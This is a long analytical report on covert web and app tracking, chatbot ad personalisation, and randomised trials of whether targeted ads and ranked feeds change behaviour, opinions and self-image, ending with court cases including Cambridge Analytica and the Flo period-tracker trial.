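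All three companies disputed the audit. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that WebXray also has a commercial interest, since it sells its software to lawyers looking for privacy violations. A cookie is evidence that a company can recognise a browser again, but it does not establish that the company sold or shared anything. Academic work supports the broader finding that many sites do not honour opt-outs. Researchers at Wesleyan University developed a test that reads the opt-out status a site records for a visitor, and Hausladen, Wang and colleagues applied it to 11,708 sites in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*. In April 2024, 45% of sites respected visitors' opt-outs, according to *Over Half of Websites Don’t Respect User Privacy*, a blog post by the security company Reflectiz.

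American banks do much worse. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) found third-party cookies on the websites of 1,454 banks, 70% of those it examined, and marketing cookies on 60%. Only 64 banks, about 3%, respected the opt-out signal. Some banks may have no legal duty to do so, since state privacy laws exempt certain institutions and financial data. The British participant was shocked to find their bank on Facebook's list, but the practice is not rare.

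### The hidden channel on Android phones

The strongest evidence of covert tracking comes from a discovery made public on 3 June 2025. In *Bridges to Self*, Vlummens, Girish and colleagues (2026) crawled the 100,000 most popular websites from New York and Frankfurt with software that imitated an Android phone, and ran 5,000 popular apps on phones they had modified to record what the apps did. They found that Meta and Yandex were linking people's web browsing to the companies' own apps through localhost, an address that programs use to communicate with others on the same device.

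Meta's version began when someone opened the Facebook or Instagram app and then switched to a browser. The app kept listening on localhost in the background. If the person visited a site with Meta's pixel, the pixel's script sent Meta the page's address and a cookie that identified the browser on that site. The script also passed the cookie to the app, using a technology meant for video calls. The app then sent the cookie to Meta under the person's account, so Meta could link the page visit to the account.

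Normally, a cookie set under a site's own name cannot follow someone to other sites or reveal who they are. The hidden channel removed that protection, even for people who were not logged in to Facebook in their browser, used private browsing, or had cleared their cookies. Yandex sent the information in the other direction. Its apps, including its maps and browser, passed the phone's advertising identifier and other device identifiers to the script on the web page, which forwarded them to Yandex.

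Archived web data showed that Yandex had done this since February 2017 and Meta since September 2024. In the April 2025 crawl, 17,368 sites visited from the United States and 15,819 visited from the EU tried to open a channel of the type Meta used, and Meta's script was responsible for 99% of them. Yandex's method appeared on about 1,300 sites. When the researchers revisited the affected sites from the EU without touching any consent banner, Meta's script still tried to contact the app on 76% of its sites, and Yandex's did so on 84%.

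Users could hardly have noticed the tracking, and even experts had trouble detecting it. Yandex's apps waited about three days before they started listening, whereas researchers usually test an app for minutes or hours. Web developers asked on Meta's forum in September 2024 why its pixel was contacting localhost, but nobody answered. Meta later switched to a method that did not show up in the browser tools developers normally use.

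Both companies stopped on the day of the announcement, and the next crawl found 97.5% fewer American sites using Meta's type of channel. Android Authority's *This Android loophole could have let your apps spy* (2025) reports their explanations. Yandex denied that it had identified anyone or collected sensitive information, and said the feature was meant only to "improve personalization within our apps". Meta said it had paused the feature while it discussed a "potential miscommunication" with Google about its policies. Google said the practice broke the rules of its app store.

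In May 2025, within weeks of Chrome's engineers announcing that they would disable the technique Meta's pixel relied on, the pixel switched to a similar one. A misunderstanding about policy would not easily explain this change. Chrome has since begun asking users for permission before a website can contact their own device, but as of January 2026 that protection covered video-call connections only as an experiment. Vlummens and colleagues found further ways around the protection, but no sign that anyone was using them. They saw no such tracking on iPhones, where it is technically possible but harder.

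### Who sends data to Facebook

A crawler records only what passes through the browser, so it misses purchases that businesses report from their own servers. To get round this, Consumer Reports, an American non-profit organisation that tests products, asked volunteers to download two files from Facebook and donate them. One file lists companies that uploaded the volunteer's details to target them with advertisements. The other lists the volunteer's actions that companies reported, such as viewing a page or buying something in a shop.

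Consumer Reports' *Who Shares Your Information With Facebook* examined the files of 709 volunteers. The files named 186,892 companies, according to The Markup's *Each Facebook user is monitored by thousands of companies* (2024). The average volunteer appeared in data from 2,230 companies, and some appeared in data from more than 7,000. LiveRamp, a data broker, had sent data about 96% of the volunteers. The 100 companies that appeared most often included 39 retailers and consumer brands, 28 agencies and service providers, 19 data brokers and 4 political firms.

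The British study of Facebook's tracking tool found an average of 425 companies per person, but it had data from only six people, and the tool did not show uploaded customer lists. Consumer Reports' larger figure therefore covers more kinds of sharing. Its volunteers were not typical of Americans. Most were probably members of the organisation, and many cared about privacy and may have blocked trackers, which would have lowered their counts. Consumer Reports also counted every name as a separate company, although one business may appear under several names.

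Facebook's labels made it hard for volunteers to find out from their own files who had shared their data. Only 34% of the companies were listed with a web address, and more than 7,000 had names that nobody could trace, such as a string of digits.

The data in these files went to Facebook, so the files are not evidence for the common fear that Facebook sells people's profiles.

### From an app to a data broker

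Other data leaves apps and websites through advertising auctions. If a free weather app sells its advertising space this way, for example, the bid request that Binns describes can carry the phone's GPS coordinates and identifier. Any bidder can keep a copy unless a contract forbids it and someone enforces that contract.

A company that stores these requests for months has a record of where each phone has been. The record can usually be tied to a person without a name, because a phone that is at one address at night and another during working hours usually belongs to one identifiable person. The company can sell the record to a data broker. The weather app's developer may have no contract with the broker and may never have heard of it.

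In January 2025, hackers posted a sample of data online that they claimed to have stolen from Gravy Analytics, an American location data broker. Its parent company, Unacast, told Norway's data protection authority that someone had used a misappropriated key to enter its cloud storage. Baptiste Robert, a French security researcher, counted more than 30 million location points in the sample, including some at the White House, the Kremlin and military bases. *Wired* and 404 Media reported that the files listed thousands of apps, including Tinder and Candy Crush. Tinder denied having any relationship with Gravy Analytics.

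Tinder's denial could be true even though its name appears in the files, because the data seems to have come at least partly from advertising auctions. Locations leaked twice in this case, first to strangers through the auctions, which share them by design, and then to criminals through the breach. The worries about secret sales and theft that Pew recorded are closely connected, since a thief can take location histories from a broker only because apps and auctions supplied them.

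One leak is not enough to estimate how often brokers lose data, and the sample that hackers choose to publish may not represent the rest. But the leak does show that such records exist outside the apps that collected them, which traffic measurements alone could not show.

### Conversations with chatbots

For chatbots, the main evidence comes from the companies' own statements. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise posts and advertisements. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or advertisements for boots. The change initially excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea.

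Meta said it would not use conversations with its assistant about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to show people advertisements. It did not mention recommended posts in that promise. Someone who tells the assistant about a diagnosis would therefore have to trust Meta both to recognise the subject as sensitive and to keep it from influencing the feed.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. The company said it would match ads to the topic of the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, to past chats and earlier responses to ads. It also said advertisers would receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and could not read the chats.

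A chat can reveal much more than a page visit. Meta learned from Ana's browser which article about incontinence she had opened, but her messages to a chatbot might include how long she had had the problem, what she had tried and whether she had told her partner. People also choose to type this information, so its collection isn't hidden. Any covert part would be an inference or use they did not expect.

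Researchers could test the companies' descriptions by setting up matching accounts, using half of them to discuss a subject with the chatbot, and comparing the advertisements and posts each group then saw. A difference would show that the chats had an effect. Even if the groups saw much the same things, the company might have stored an inference for later use.

### Do phones listen?

In a 2019 Consumer Reports survey, 43% of American smartphone owners believed their phones recorded their conversations without permission. Some respondents to the EU's consultation were also convinced of this. The belief usually starts with an experience such as talking to a friend about a trip to Lisbon and then seeing an advertisement for flights there.

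The largest direct test of covert recording by phone apps is a 2018 study by Elleen Pan and colleagues at Northeastern University in Boston. They analysed the code of 17,260 Android apps and used automated software to operate apps on real phones while recording the network traffic. More than 9,000 of the apps had permission to use the camera and microphone. The researchers found no app that secretly switched on the microphone and sent out the recording. Some apps did send pictures or videos of their own screens to other companies. One, the delivery service GoPuff, sent a recording that included the page where customers typed their postcode.

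The test could not rule out secret listening. Its software tapped at random, so it may have missed situations that would trigger a recording. An app could also have turned speech into text on the phone and sent only a few keywords, which the researchers might not have recognised. Yandex's three-day delay shows that a company can hide behaviour from short tests. The apps tested are also eight years out of date. However, newer versions of Android and iOS show an indicator when an app uses the microphone, so secret recording would now be harder to hide.

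The best evidence for the belief that phones listen to conversations to target advertisements came from Cox Media Group, an American media company. In late 2023, 404 Media reported that the company was advertising a service called "Active Listening", which it said could use conversations near phones, smart televisions and other devices to target advertisements. The following year, 404 Media published a sales presentation making similar claims. Cox Media Group said that its businesses did not listen to conversations and used only aggregated, encrypted data from other companies. The reports showed that the company had tried to sell such a service, but not that any phone had recorded conversations, and the company had an obvious reason to exaggerate to advertisers.

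Some devices record more than people expect. Cyphers and Gebhart note that Amazon and Google both let employees listen to recordings from their home assistants. But people talk to these products on purpose, so the recordings are not evidence that phones listen to people for advertisers. Cyphers and Gebhart argue that Facebook does not listen because it does not need to. This is their judgement and not a test result, but ordinary data can explain most of the experiences that lead people to believe their phones are listening.

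In the Lisbon example, the friend may have searched for flights before or after dinner. If both phones used the same Wi-Fi, they shared an internet address, which trackers can use to link devices. The friends may also have similar interests, so an airline targeting people similar to its customers could reach both of them. Perhaps they were talking about Lisbon because their feeds had already shown them both posts about it, based on their interest in travel.

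Coincidence also explains some cases. As an invented example, suppose someone mentions 20 things a day that a company might sell and sees 100 advertisements a day, and each advertisement has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching any given topic. They can expect 20 × 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2 matches a day, or one every five days. Even someone who gets only one match a month will probably remember it and forget the thousands of advertisements that matched nothing.

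On the day Meta announced that it would use AI chats for personalisation, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, posted a video denying that the company listens through people's microphones. Anyone who discussed a trip with Meta's assistant would still be telling the company about it. People who believe their phones listen to them are probably wrong about the method, but they are right that advertisements can be based on private matters they never meant to share with a company.

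### What outsiders cannot see

The measurements most clearly support the worry about covert tracking. Meta's and Yandex's channel on Android was secret, and much of the tracking on ordinary websites starts before the user has answered a cookie banner. The measurements also support the worry about data leakage, although the evidence is stronger for intentional sharing by companies than for breaches, which outsiders learn about only when somebody reports or publishes one. Rejecting cookies prevented most of the additional requests that accepting would have caused, so the common feeling that refusing is pointless is too pessimistic.

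These measurements do not show how companies use the data they receive. Vlummens and colleagues could establish that Meta received the information it needed to connect browsing with accounts, but not whether it used the connection to rank posts, choose advertisements or only count sales. They also could not see whether Meta deleted the links after June 2025. Yandex's statement is more informative about use than any traffic log, because the company said that the purpose was personalisation.

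Browser measurements may become less useful as companies switch to sending data from their own servers instead of through the browser. A crawl in a few years could find far fewer trackers even if shops were sending Facebook just as much data. Anyone who used crawls to judge whether a new privacy law had worked would then wrongly conclude that tracking had fallen. Donated files like those Consumer Reports collected can reveal some of these transfers, but only if platforms list them honestly and under recognisable names.

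The largest gap in these measurements is the data an app collects for its own use. Crawlers look for third parties, so they would find no tracking in a video app that recorded every pause, replay and late-night session for its own feed but sent nothing elsewhere. Recommendation systems rely most on these records. No crawl or traffic log can show that an app has inferred loneliness or low self-esteem from them, or that it used the inference to choose what to show. Regulators can demand internal documents and employees can leak them, but otherwise researchers have to change what people see and measure whether this affects them.

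## Experiments on whether personalisation changes behaviour and self-image

Randomised trials can show whether a feed or an advertisement changes people. Researchers often measure the change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people vary. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would make men 7 millimetres taller on average.

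### When an advertisement works as a label

Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, ran the experiments that come closest to testing the worry about identity manipulation. They started from the way people respond to labels. In an older study that they describe in The Conversation, people who had been called "charitable" after a donation were more likely to donate again. Summers and colleagues suspected that a behaviourally targeted advertisement, chosen from a person's searches or purchases, could have a similar effect without naming the trait. A woman who knows that her browsing brought her an advertisement for a green product may conclude that the marketer thinks she cares about the environment, adjust her view of herself to match, and act on it.

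According to Ohio State University, four experiments supported this account, including one in which 188 college students first spent ten minutes online. People who knew that an advertisement was based on their behaviour came to see themselves more as it implied, for example as more sophisticated or more outdoorsy. Untargeted advertisements did not have this effect, nor did those targeted by age or sex. PsyPost reports that participants who received a targeted advertisement for an environmentally friendly product were later more likely to donate to an environmental cause. The product's appeal alone would not explain the donations.

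The effect also required the targeting to be at least moderately accurate. An advertisement for hiking boots would not persuade someone with no interest in the outdoors that she loves mountains, but it might persuade someone who has looked at a tent. If she then buys boots, her profile will record a stronger interest in the outdoors, and the company will have helped make its own guess about her correct.

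The experiments do not support the fear that hidden targeting changes self-image in this way, because the effect depended on people knowing about the targeting. Marek, who sees dating advertisements without knowing that an app has inferred he is lonely, has no label to live up to. When the research came out, surveys suggested that few people understood the small icon that marks targeted advertisements, so a clearer notice could even spread the effect by leading more people to read advertisements as judgements of themselves. Even without a notice, TikTok users who believe that the algorithm has worked out who they are might treat their feeds as labels in the same way, but the experiments tested only advertisements.

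The evidence for the effect is thin. No large repeat of the experiments seems to have appeared. The nearest follow-up is Megan French's 2018 research, in which career recommendations presented as drawing on everything in women's Facebook accounts influenced how the women saw themselves. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16 ÷ d² people in each group to detect an effect of d standard deviations reliably. Even if the 188 students had formed only two groups, the experiment could have reliably detected only effects above about 0.4 standard deviations, which is large for this field. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overstate its size, because overestimates are more likely to reach significance. The experiments were also short and do not show whether anyone still felt greener a month later.

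### Advertisements matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested a form of targeting that viewers would not notice. The researchers used data from myPersonality, a Facebook app whose users had taken a 100-question personality test and shared their Likes, to pick Likes typical of introverts, such as "Stargate", and of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh". Facebook lets advertisers choose an audience by its Likes, so the researchers could reach mostly introverted or mostly extraverted people without giving them a personality test.

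The first campaign promoted a British beauty retailer to women for a week. Introverts and extraverts each saw two sets of advertisements, one designed for introverts and one for extraverts. The second promoted a crossword app in the same way, using openness to experience, a preference for novelty over convention. The third promoted a puzzle game to people who liked similar games and were, on average, introverted. It compared the company's usual advertisement, which promised intense action, with one that invited people to wind down after a hard day. The table shows purchases or installations per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the published totals.

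| Product | Matching advertisement | Other advertisement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 15.1 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| Crossword app | 661 | 507 | 154 |
| Puzzle game | 374 | 324 | 50 |

Matz and colleagues report "up to 50% more purchases". This is correct because 15.1 is about 50% higher than 9.8. The matching advertisements led to about 84 extra sales among nearly 1.6 million women, and clicks did not rise. The difference would still matter to an advertiser, because each sale cost about £8 with a matching advertisement and between £10 and £16 with a non-matching one.

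Eckles, Gordon and Johnson argued in 2018 that Facebook's software, rather than the matching, may have caused the difference. *The A-B Test Deception* sets out this argument formally. An advertiser chooses an audience, but the platform tries to show each advertisement to the people in it who are most likely to respond. Two advertisements can therefore reach different kinds of people within the same audience.

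Suppose that one in 1,000 keen cosmetics buyers makes a purchase after seeing either advertisement, and nobody else does. If the software shows the first advertisement to a group with 15% keen buyers and the second to a group with 10%, they will produce 15 and 10 sales per 100,000 viewers. That is almost exactly the gap in the beauty campaign, even though the two advertisements in this example are equally persuasive.

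Showing both sets of advertisements to both audiences rules out the possibility that one set was better for everyone, but the software could still show each advertisement to different kinds of people within each audience. The crossword campaign gives some reason to suspect this. Among people low in openness, 18,210 saw the matching advertisement and only 8,926 saw the other, whereas random assignment would normally produce groups of similar size. Unequal spending could also explain the imbalance. The whole effect also came from this audience, since people high in openness installed the app slightly less often after a matching advertisement, a difference that could be due to chance.

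*Independently testing prosocial interventions*, which collects advice from 31 researchers, gives the same warning about advertising systems and describes a solution. Researchers can randomly assign advertisements to whole districts and compare all the residents, whether or not the platform showed them an advertisement. Matz and colleagues did not do this, so their result is only suggestive.

### Messages that AI tailors

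Software can now judge which message suits which person, or write a new one for each. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* used a language model to estimate how strongly 1,552 political messages, received by British Facebook users between 2019 and 2021, would appeal to people high in openness. In a pilot, 565 participants saw five advertisements that matched their personality and five that did not, and half first got a pop-up warning about the targeting. The warning made no clear difference, and three larger studies found that matched advertisements kept an advantage despite it. A rule that requires only a label may therefore tell people they are being targeted without protecting them from the effect.

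Comparing matched messages with mismatched ones overstates the benefit of tailoring over sending everyone the same good message. Suppose that message A moves introverts' opinions by 6 points and extraverts' by 4, while message B moves them by 3 and 5. If the groups are the same size, the average movement is 5.5 points when each gets the message that suits it and 3.5 when each gets the other one. Sending message A to everyone would achieve 5 points, so tailoring gains 2 points over mismatched messages but only half a point over the single message.

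Trials that compare personalised messages with untailored ones find little advantage from personalisation. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write political messages for 8,587 people, using personal details for some of them. The untailored messages moved opinion by about six percentage points and the tailored ones by about five, a difference that could be due to chance. In 2025 Hackenburg and a larger team published results from conversations about political issues between 19 language models and almost 77,000 people. Personalisation added less than one point on average, while extra training for persuasion and instructions to supply plenty of facts added much more.

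In a trial that found the opposite, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, sex, education and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between humans. Without those details, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and could have been due to chance. Personal details may help most in a back-and-forth argument like this, where the model can adapt each reply. These trials also used a few facts about each person, whereas a platform may hold years of data on their behaviour.

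### Facebook's emotion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. Its software classed friends' posts as positive or negative if they contained at least one word from a list. It held back a share of the positive posts for some users and a share of the negative ones for others. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics published the results in the journal PNAS in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* recounts that people who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations.

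The researchers concluded that emotions had spread from person to person, but they had counted words, not measured feelings. A person whose friends seem to have no good news may keep quiet about a promotion but be just as pleased with it. Counting words also misclassifies phrases such as "not happy". The experiment shows that a hidden change to a feed slightly altered what people wrote.

The public reaction was out of proportion to the effect. Critics objected that users had agreed only to Facebook's ordinary terms of service and that no outside body had properly reviewed the ethics. PNAS responded with an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which noted questions about informed consent and the chance to opt out. People were angry that a company had secretly tried to change their mood, regardless of how well it had worked. This is a reason to treat concern about manipulation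 as partly an objection to the attempt.

Companies and researchers still run experiments on people without their knowledge. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) used Meta's advertising tools to vary the comments that Facebook users saw beneath posts, and found that opposing comments drew more interactions and link clicks than supportive ones. The researchers considered it a strength that users were unaware of the experiment, because they behaved as they normally would. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity* (2026) reports a month-long test of a new recommendation model on 516,201 users of an Asian video platform, who did not know which version they had. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment in which Netflix changed the kinds of programme it promoted to eight groups of about a million people each. The researchers compare the resulting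 variation to that in Netflix's routine tests.

### Switching the ranking off, and on

In 2020 Meta and a group of academics ran several trials on consenting users around the American election. In one, which Andrew Guess and colleagues published in 2023, some users got a chronological feed for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. Those who got the chronological feed used the platforms much less and saw different political content, but their political attitudes and their dislike of the other party did not detectably change. Other trials in the project cut reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, and these did not change attitudes either.

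The trial does not settle whether ranking affects opinion, although many people took it as proof that it does not. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to reduce unreliable news, so the feed used for comparison was not quite the usual one. A more basic problem is that the trial took a ranked feed away from people who had used one for years. If the ranking had already influenced them, removing it for three months would not necessarily undo that.

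Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching to and from the algorithmic feed. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the trial. Before it began, 76% had used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The trial therefore had four groups, two that switched feeds and two that stayed on the same one.

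Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinion to the right. About 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Ukraine's president was viewed negatively by 41% of those who switched and 33% of those who stayed. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. People who switched the algorithm off did not shift back.

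Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts people followed while using X's algorithm, which would still shape their feed after they left it. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists and showed fewer posts from news organisations. Of the people who switched to it, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, against 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They kept following those accounts. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, about 60% more of its posts would have come from conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

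The "on" result comes from about 1,200 people, and the shift could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations. These people had turned down the default feed before the trial, so they may respond to feeds differently from other users. Those whose opinions shifted were mostly Republicans and independents. The trial also cannot separate the effect of personalisation from that of a general slant, because a feed that showed everyone the same extra conservative posts might have had the same effect.

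*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses records of past activity to model the effects of chronological feeds. In the model, these feeds lowered engagement on average but raised it in about a third of the months, so a trial of a few weeks could fall in an unrepresentative month.

### Reordering what people already see

Browser extensions let researchers rearrange a feed without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved such posts down for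 some people and added more of them for others.

People who saw less hostility rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 than their comparison group did, and people who saw more hostility rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also changed by about four or five points while people scrolled, but the effect was gone by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience. They knew they were in a study but could not see what the extension did, so this is fairly good evidence that changing the ranking can change people's feelings without their noticing.

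A week is too short to show much about whether such effects last. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month trial around the 2024 American election, in which 9,386 participants saw either the usual ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some of the alternatives favoured posts that people on both sides would value, and one added reliable news. Together, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, including a 1.5-degree narrowing of the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one. Hostility has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the narrowing is equivalent to two and a half years of that growth.

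Stray and colleagues chose ten main outcomes in advance, and three of them changed. Well-being did not change, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people scroll on their phones, so the real effect of a different ranking might be larger.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on an imitation of YouTube, using real videos about gun control and the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations. In the slanted version, three of the four agreed with the video they had just watched, and in the balanced version two did. The slanted version changed what people watched. For example, it lowered the share of liberal videos that conservatives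 chose by 12 percentage points. Participants' opinions hardly changed. The few clear shifts were three to five points on a 100-point scale, and most results could have been due to chance.

The average viewing session lasted 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small, vulnerable groups. In their fourth experiment, they showed some people increasingly extreme videos in a fixed order, because the real recommendations they had collected did not become more extreme. Hosseinmardi (2024) used software that copied real users' viewing histories and then followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the recommendations led to less partisan material than the users themselves had chosen.

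Recommendations seem to have a stronger effect on how long people watch. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign on a video platform that changed at most one in 400 of the recommendations users received. Total use rose by about 2% that week and use at night by nearly 15%, and some of the increase lasted several more weeks. The recommendation system had adapted to users' responses, which spread the effect well beyond the videos the campaign had promoted.

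### The sizes side by side

The next table puts the main results into standard deviations where possible.

| Experiment | People | Exposure | What changed | Size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's emotion experiment | 689,003 | 1 week | Positive words written | 0.02 |
| Matz and colleagues, beauty products | 3.1 million | 1 week | Purchases | 0.005 |
| Matz and colleagues, crossword app | 84,176 | 12 days | Installations | 0.02 |
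| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | About 1,200 | 7 weeks | Political opinions | 0.12 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | About 3,800 | 7 weeks | Political opinions | 0.02, could be chance |
| Piccardi and colleagues, less hostility | 727 | 1 week | Warmth towards the other party | About 0.1 |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | 6 months | Hostility between parties | 0.03 |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 | 23 minutes | Opinions on one issue | 0 to about 0.2 |

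The figures for Piccardi and Liu are rough because they assume that people's answers spread by 20 to 25 points on a 100-point scale. For Matz, the effect size is the difference in purchase or installation rates divided by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome. This measure makes an effect on any rare event look unimportant, while "50% more purchases" makes it look huge. The emotion experiment and the advertising campaigns were large enough to detect effects that a study of a few thousand volunteers would miss, so sample size also partly explains the small numbers in those rows.

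Small average effects can add up across a large platform. If a platform with 100 million adult users made the same change as the six-month trial, and each user's hostility to the other party fell by the trial's average of 0.03 standard deviations, the share of extremely hostile users would fall from an assumed 10% to about 9.5%, or roughly 500,000 fewer people. If the matched beauty advertisements reached 50 million women with the same results, they would bring about 2,650 extra sales. Kramer and colleagues made a similar calculation for Facebook and estimated that their effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

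On the day of the 2010 congressional election, Facebook showed about 60 million Americans a reminder to vote that included the faces of friends who had voted. Researchers estimated that it led to some 340,000 extra votes, or about one for every 180 people who saw it, and that most of these came through friends. *Social influence and political mobilization* repeated the experiment in 2012, testing the reminder banner separately from the posts about friends' voting, and again found a rise in turnout. The reminder was the same for nearly everyone, so its reach did not depend on personalisation.

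These calculations are valid only if the effect stays the same at scale and does not fade. They also don't show who changes. An average effect of 0.03 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by an amount too small to notice, or that three people in a hundred moved by a whole standard deviation and the rest not at all. The second possibility would matter far more for concerns about identity, but a trial that reports only averages cannot distinguish between the two.

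### Why weeks are too short for identity

None of the feed trials asked people how they saw themselves. The nearest measure was party loyalty in the X trial, which did not change. According to the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that deeper political identities may need much longer than several weeks to shift. That claim is hard to test, because finding no change after seven weeks fits both a slow effect and no effect.

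Trials of slow effects gain far more from running longer than from adding participants. Suppose a feed strengthens one part of people's self-image by 0.01 standard deviations a month. After five years the change would be 0.6, which is large. After seven weeks it would be about 0.016, and a trial would need around 62,500 people in each group to detect it, by the rule 16 ÷ d², where d is the change in standard deviations. After two years the change would be 0.24, and fewer than 300 people in each group would be enough.

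The other obstacle is that most adults would already have used ranked feeds for years before joining a trial, as most participants in the Meta and X trials had.

Observational studies can cover longer periods than experiments, but they don't assign people to groups at random. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (2026) compared people's writing before and after they used different feeds on the social network Bluesky. The writing of people who used Blacksky, a feed for Black users and their culture, changed more deeply than that of people who used a news feed. The changes were in how they expressed emotion and in their use of pronouns, which may reflect a stronger sense of "we". But people who join a community feed usually already care about the community, and their writing might have changed without the feed.

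A better design would recruit people who are new to a platform, randomly assign them to a feed that uses a profile or one that does not, and follow them for at least two years. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not use a profile. Every few months, participants would complete the sentence "I am..." ten times and say how important each answer is to them, in a survey that did not mention the feed. Friends who didn't know which feed a participant had could also describe that person. A third group could have a profile-based feed that limited how often it returned to one inferred trait, such as an illness, to test whether repetition caused any change. After two years, half of each group would swap feeds to test whether any change lasted.

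Friends influence one another, so it would be best to assign whole schools or towns instead of individuals. People would also drop out. In the six-month trial, responses fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last. Participants would use other apps that the researchers did not control. A browser extension would not change what they saw on their phones, so the platform would have to cooperate. Participants would need to agree to a long study of their feed without learning what it was testing, and be free to leave at any time. Facebook did not give its users these protections in its 2012 experiment.

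Even a clear difference would show only that the feed had changed how people describe themselves. To learn whether the change was against their will, researchers could give participants their first answers and a record of what the feed had shown them, then ask whether they were content with the change.

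## Court cases, regulators' findings and legal limits

Courts and regulators can obtain evidence that crawlers miss, because they can order a company to hand over source code and internal documents and make its engineers testify under oath. The record proves more if the case went to trial, because a judge or jury weighed evidence that both sides could challenge. A settlement usually leaves the allegations untested, and the company seldom admits them.

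The United States has no general national privacy law, so the FTC relies mainly on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Many American cases therefore depend on what a company told its users rather than on what data it collected.

### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 about 300,000 people took a personality quiz on Facebook made by Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University. At the time, Facebook also let apps read data about users' friends, such as the pages they liked. The quiz gathered data from up to 87 million profiles, almost all belonging to friends who had no reason to know. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in December 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted, but did not notify the people affected until 2018.

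The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), seized the consultancy's servers and reported to Parliament in October 2020. It found that the company had mostly used familiar methods and commonly available technology. Staff had doubted whether its predictions were accurate, and its claim to hold thousands of data points on every American adult looked exaggerated. This supports critics such as Doctorow and Vinsel. The ICO did not measure whether the advertisements changed any votes. The case is therefore strong evidence of data leakage but weak evidence of manipulation.

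The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the most the law then allowed, and in 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty. In 2022 Meta agreed to pay users $725 million to settle a class action.

The largest penalty came in 2026. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026) reports that a jury found Meta liable in September for more than 43 million violations of New Mexico's consumer protection laws, and that a judge set the $25 billion penalty in October. The penalty works out to about $580 per violation, with about 20 violations for each resident of the state. Meta said it would appeal. Its lawyers had called the evidence outdated and said that the state had found only one other such breach in five years.

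The $25 billion covers more than leaked data. According to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026), the state also accused Meta of lying about how it handled hate speech and misinformation.

### The period tracker that reported to Meta

Between 2016 and 2019, Flo, an app for tracking periods and pregnancies, contained code from Meta that reported users' activity to Meta. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) recounts the evidence a jury heard that year about how this worked. Flo made every new user answer a short survey. If she chose "I want to get pregnant" and tapped "Next", the app logged an event named after the question, with her answer as its value, and Meta's code sent both to Meta. The steps took microseconds, and she could not see them.

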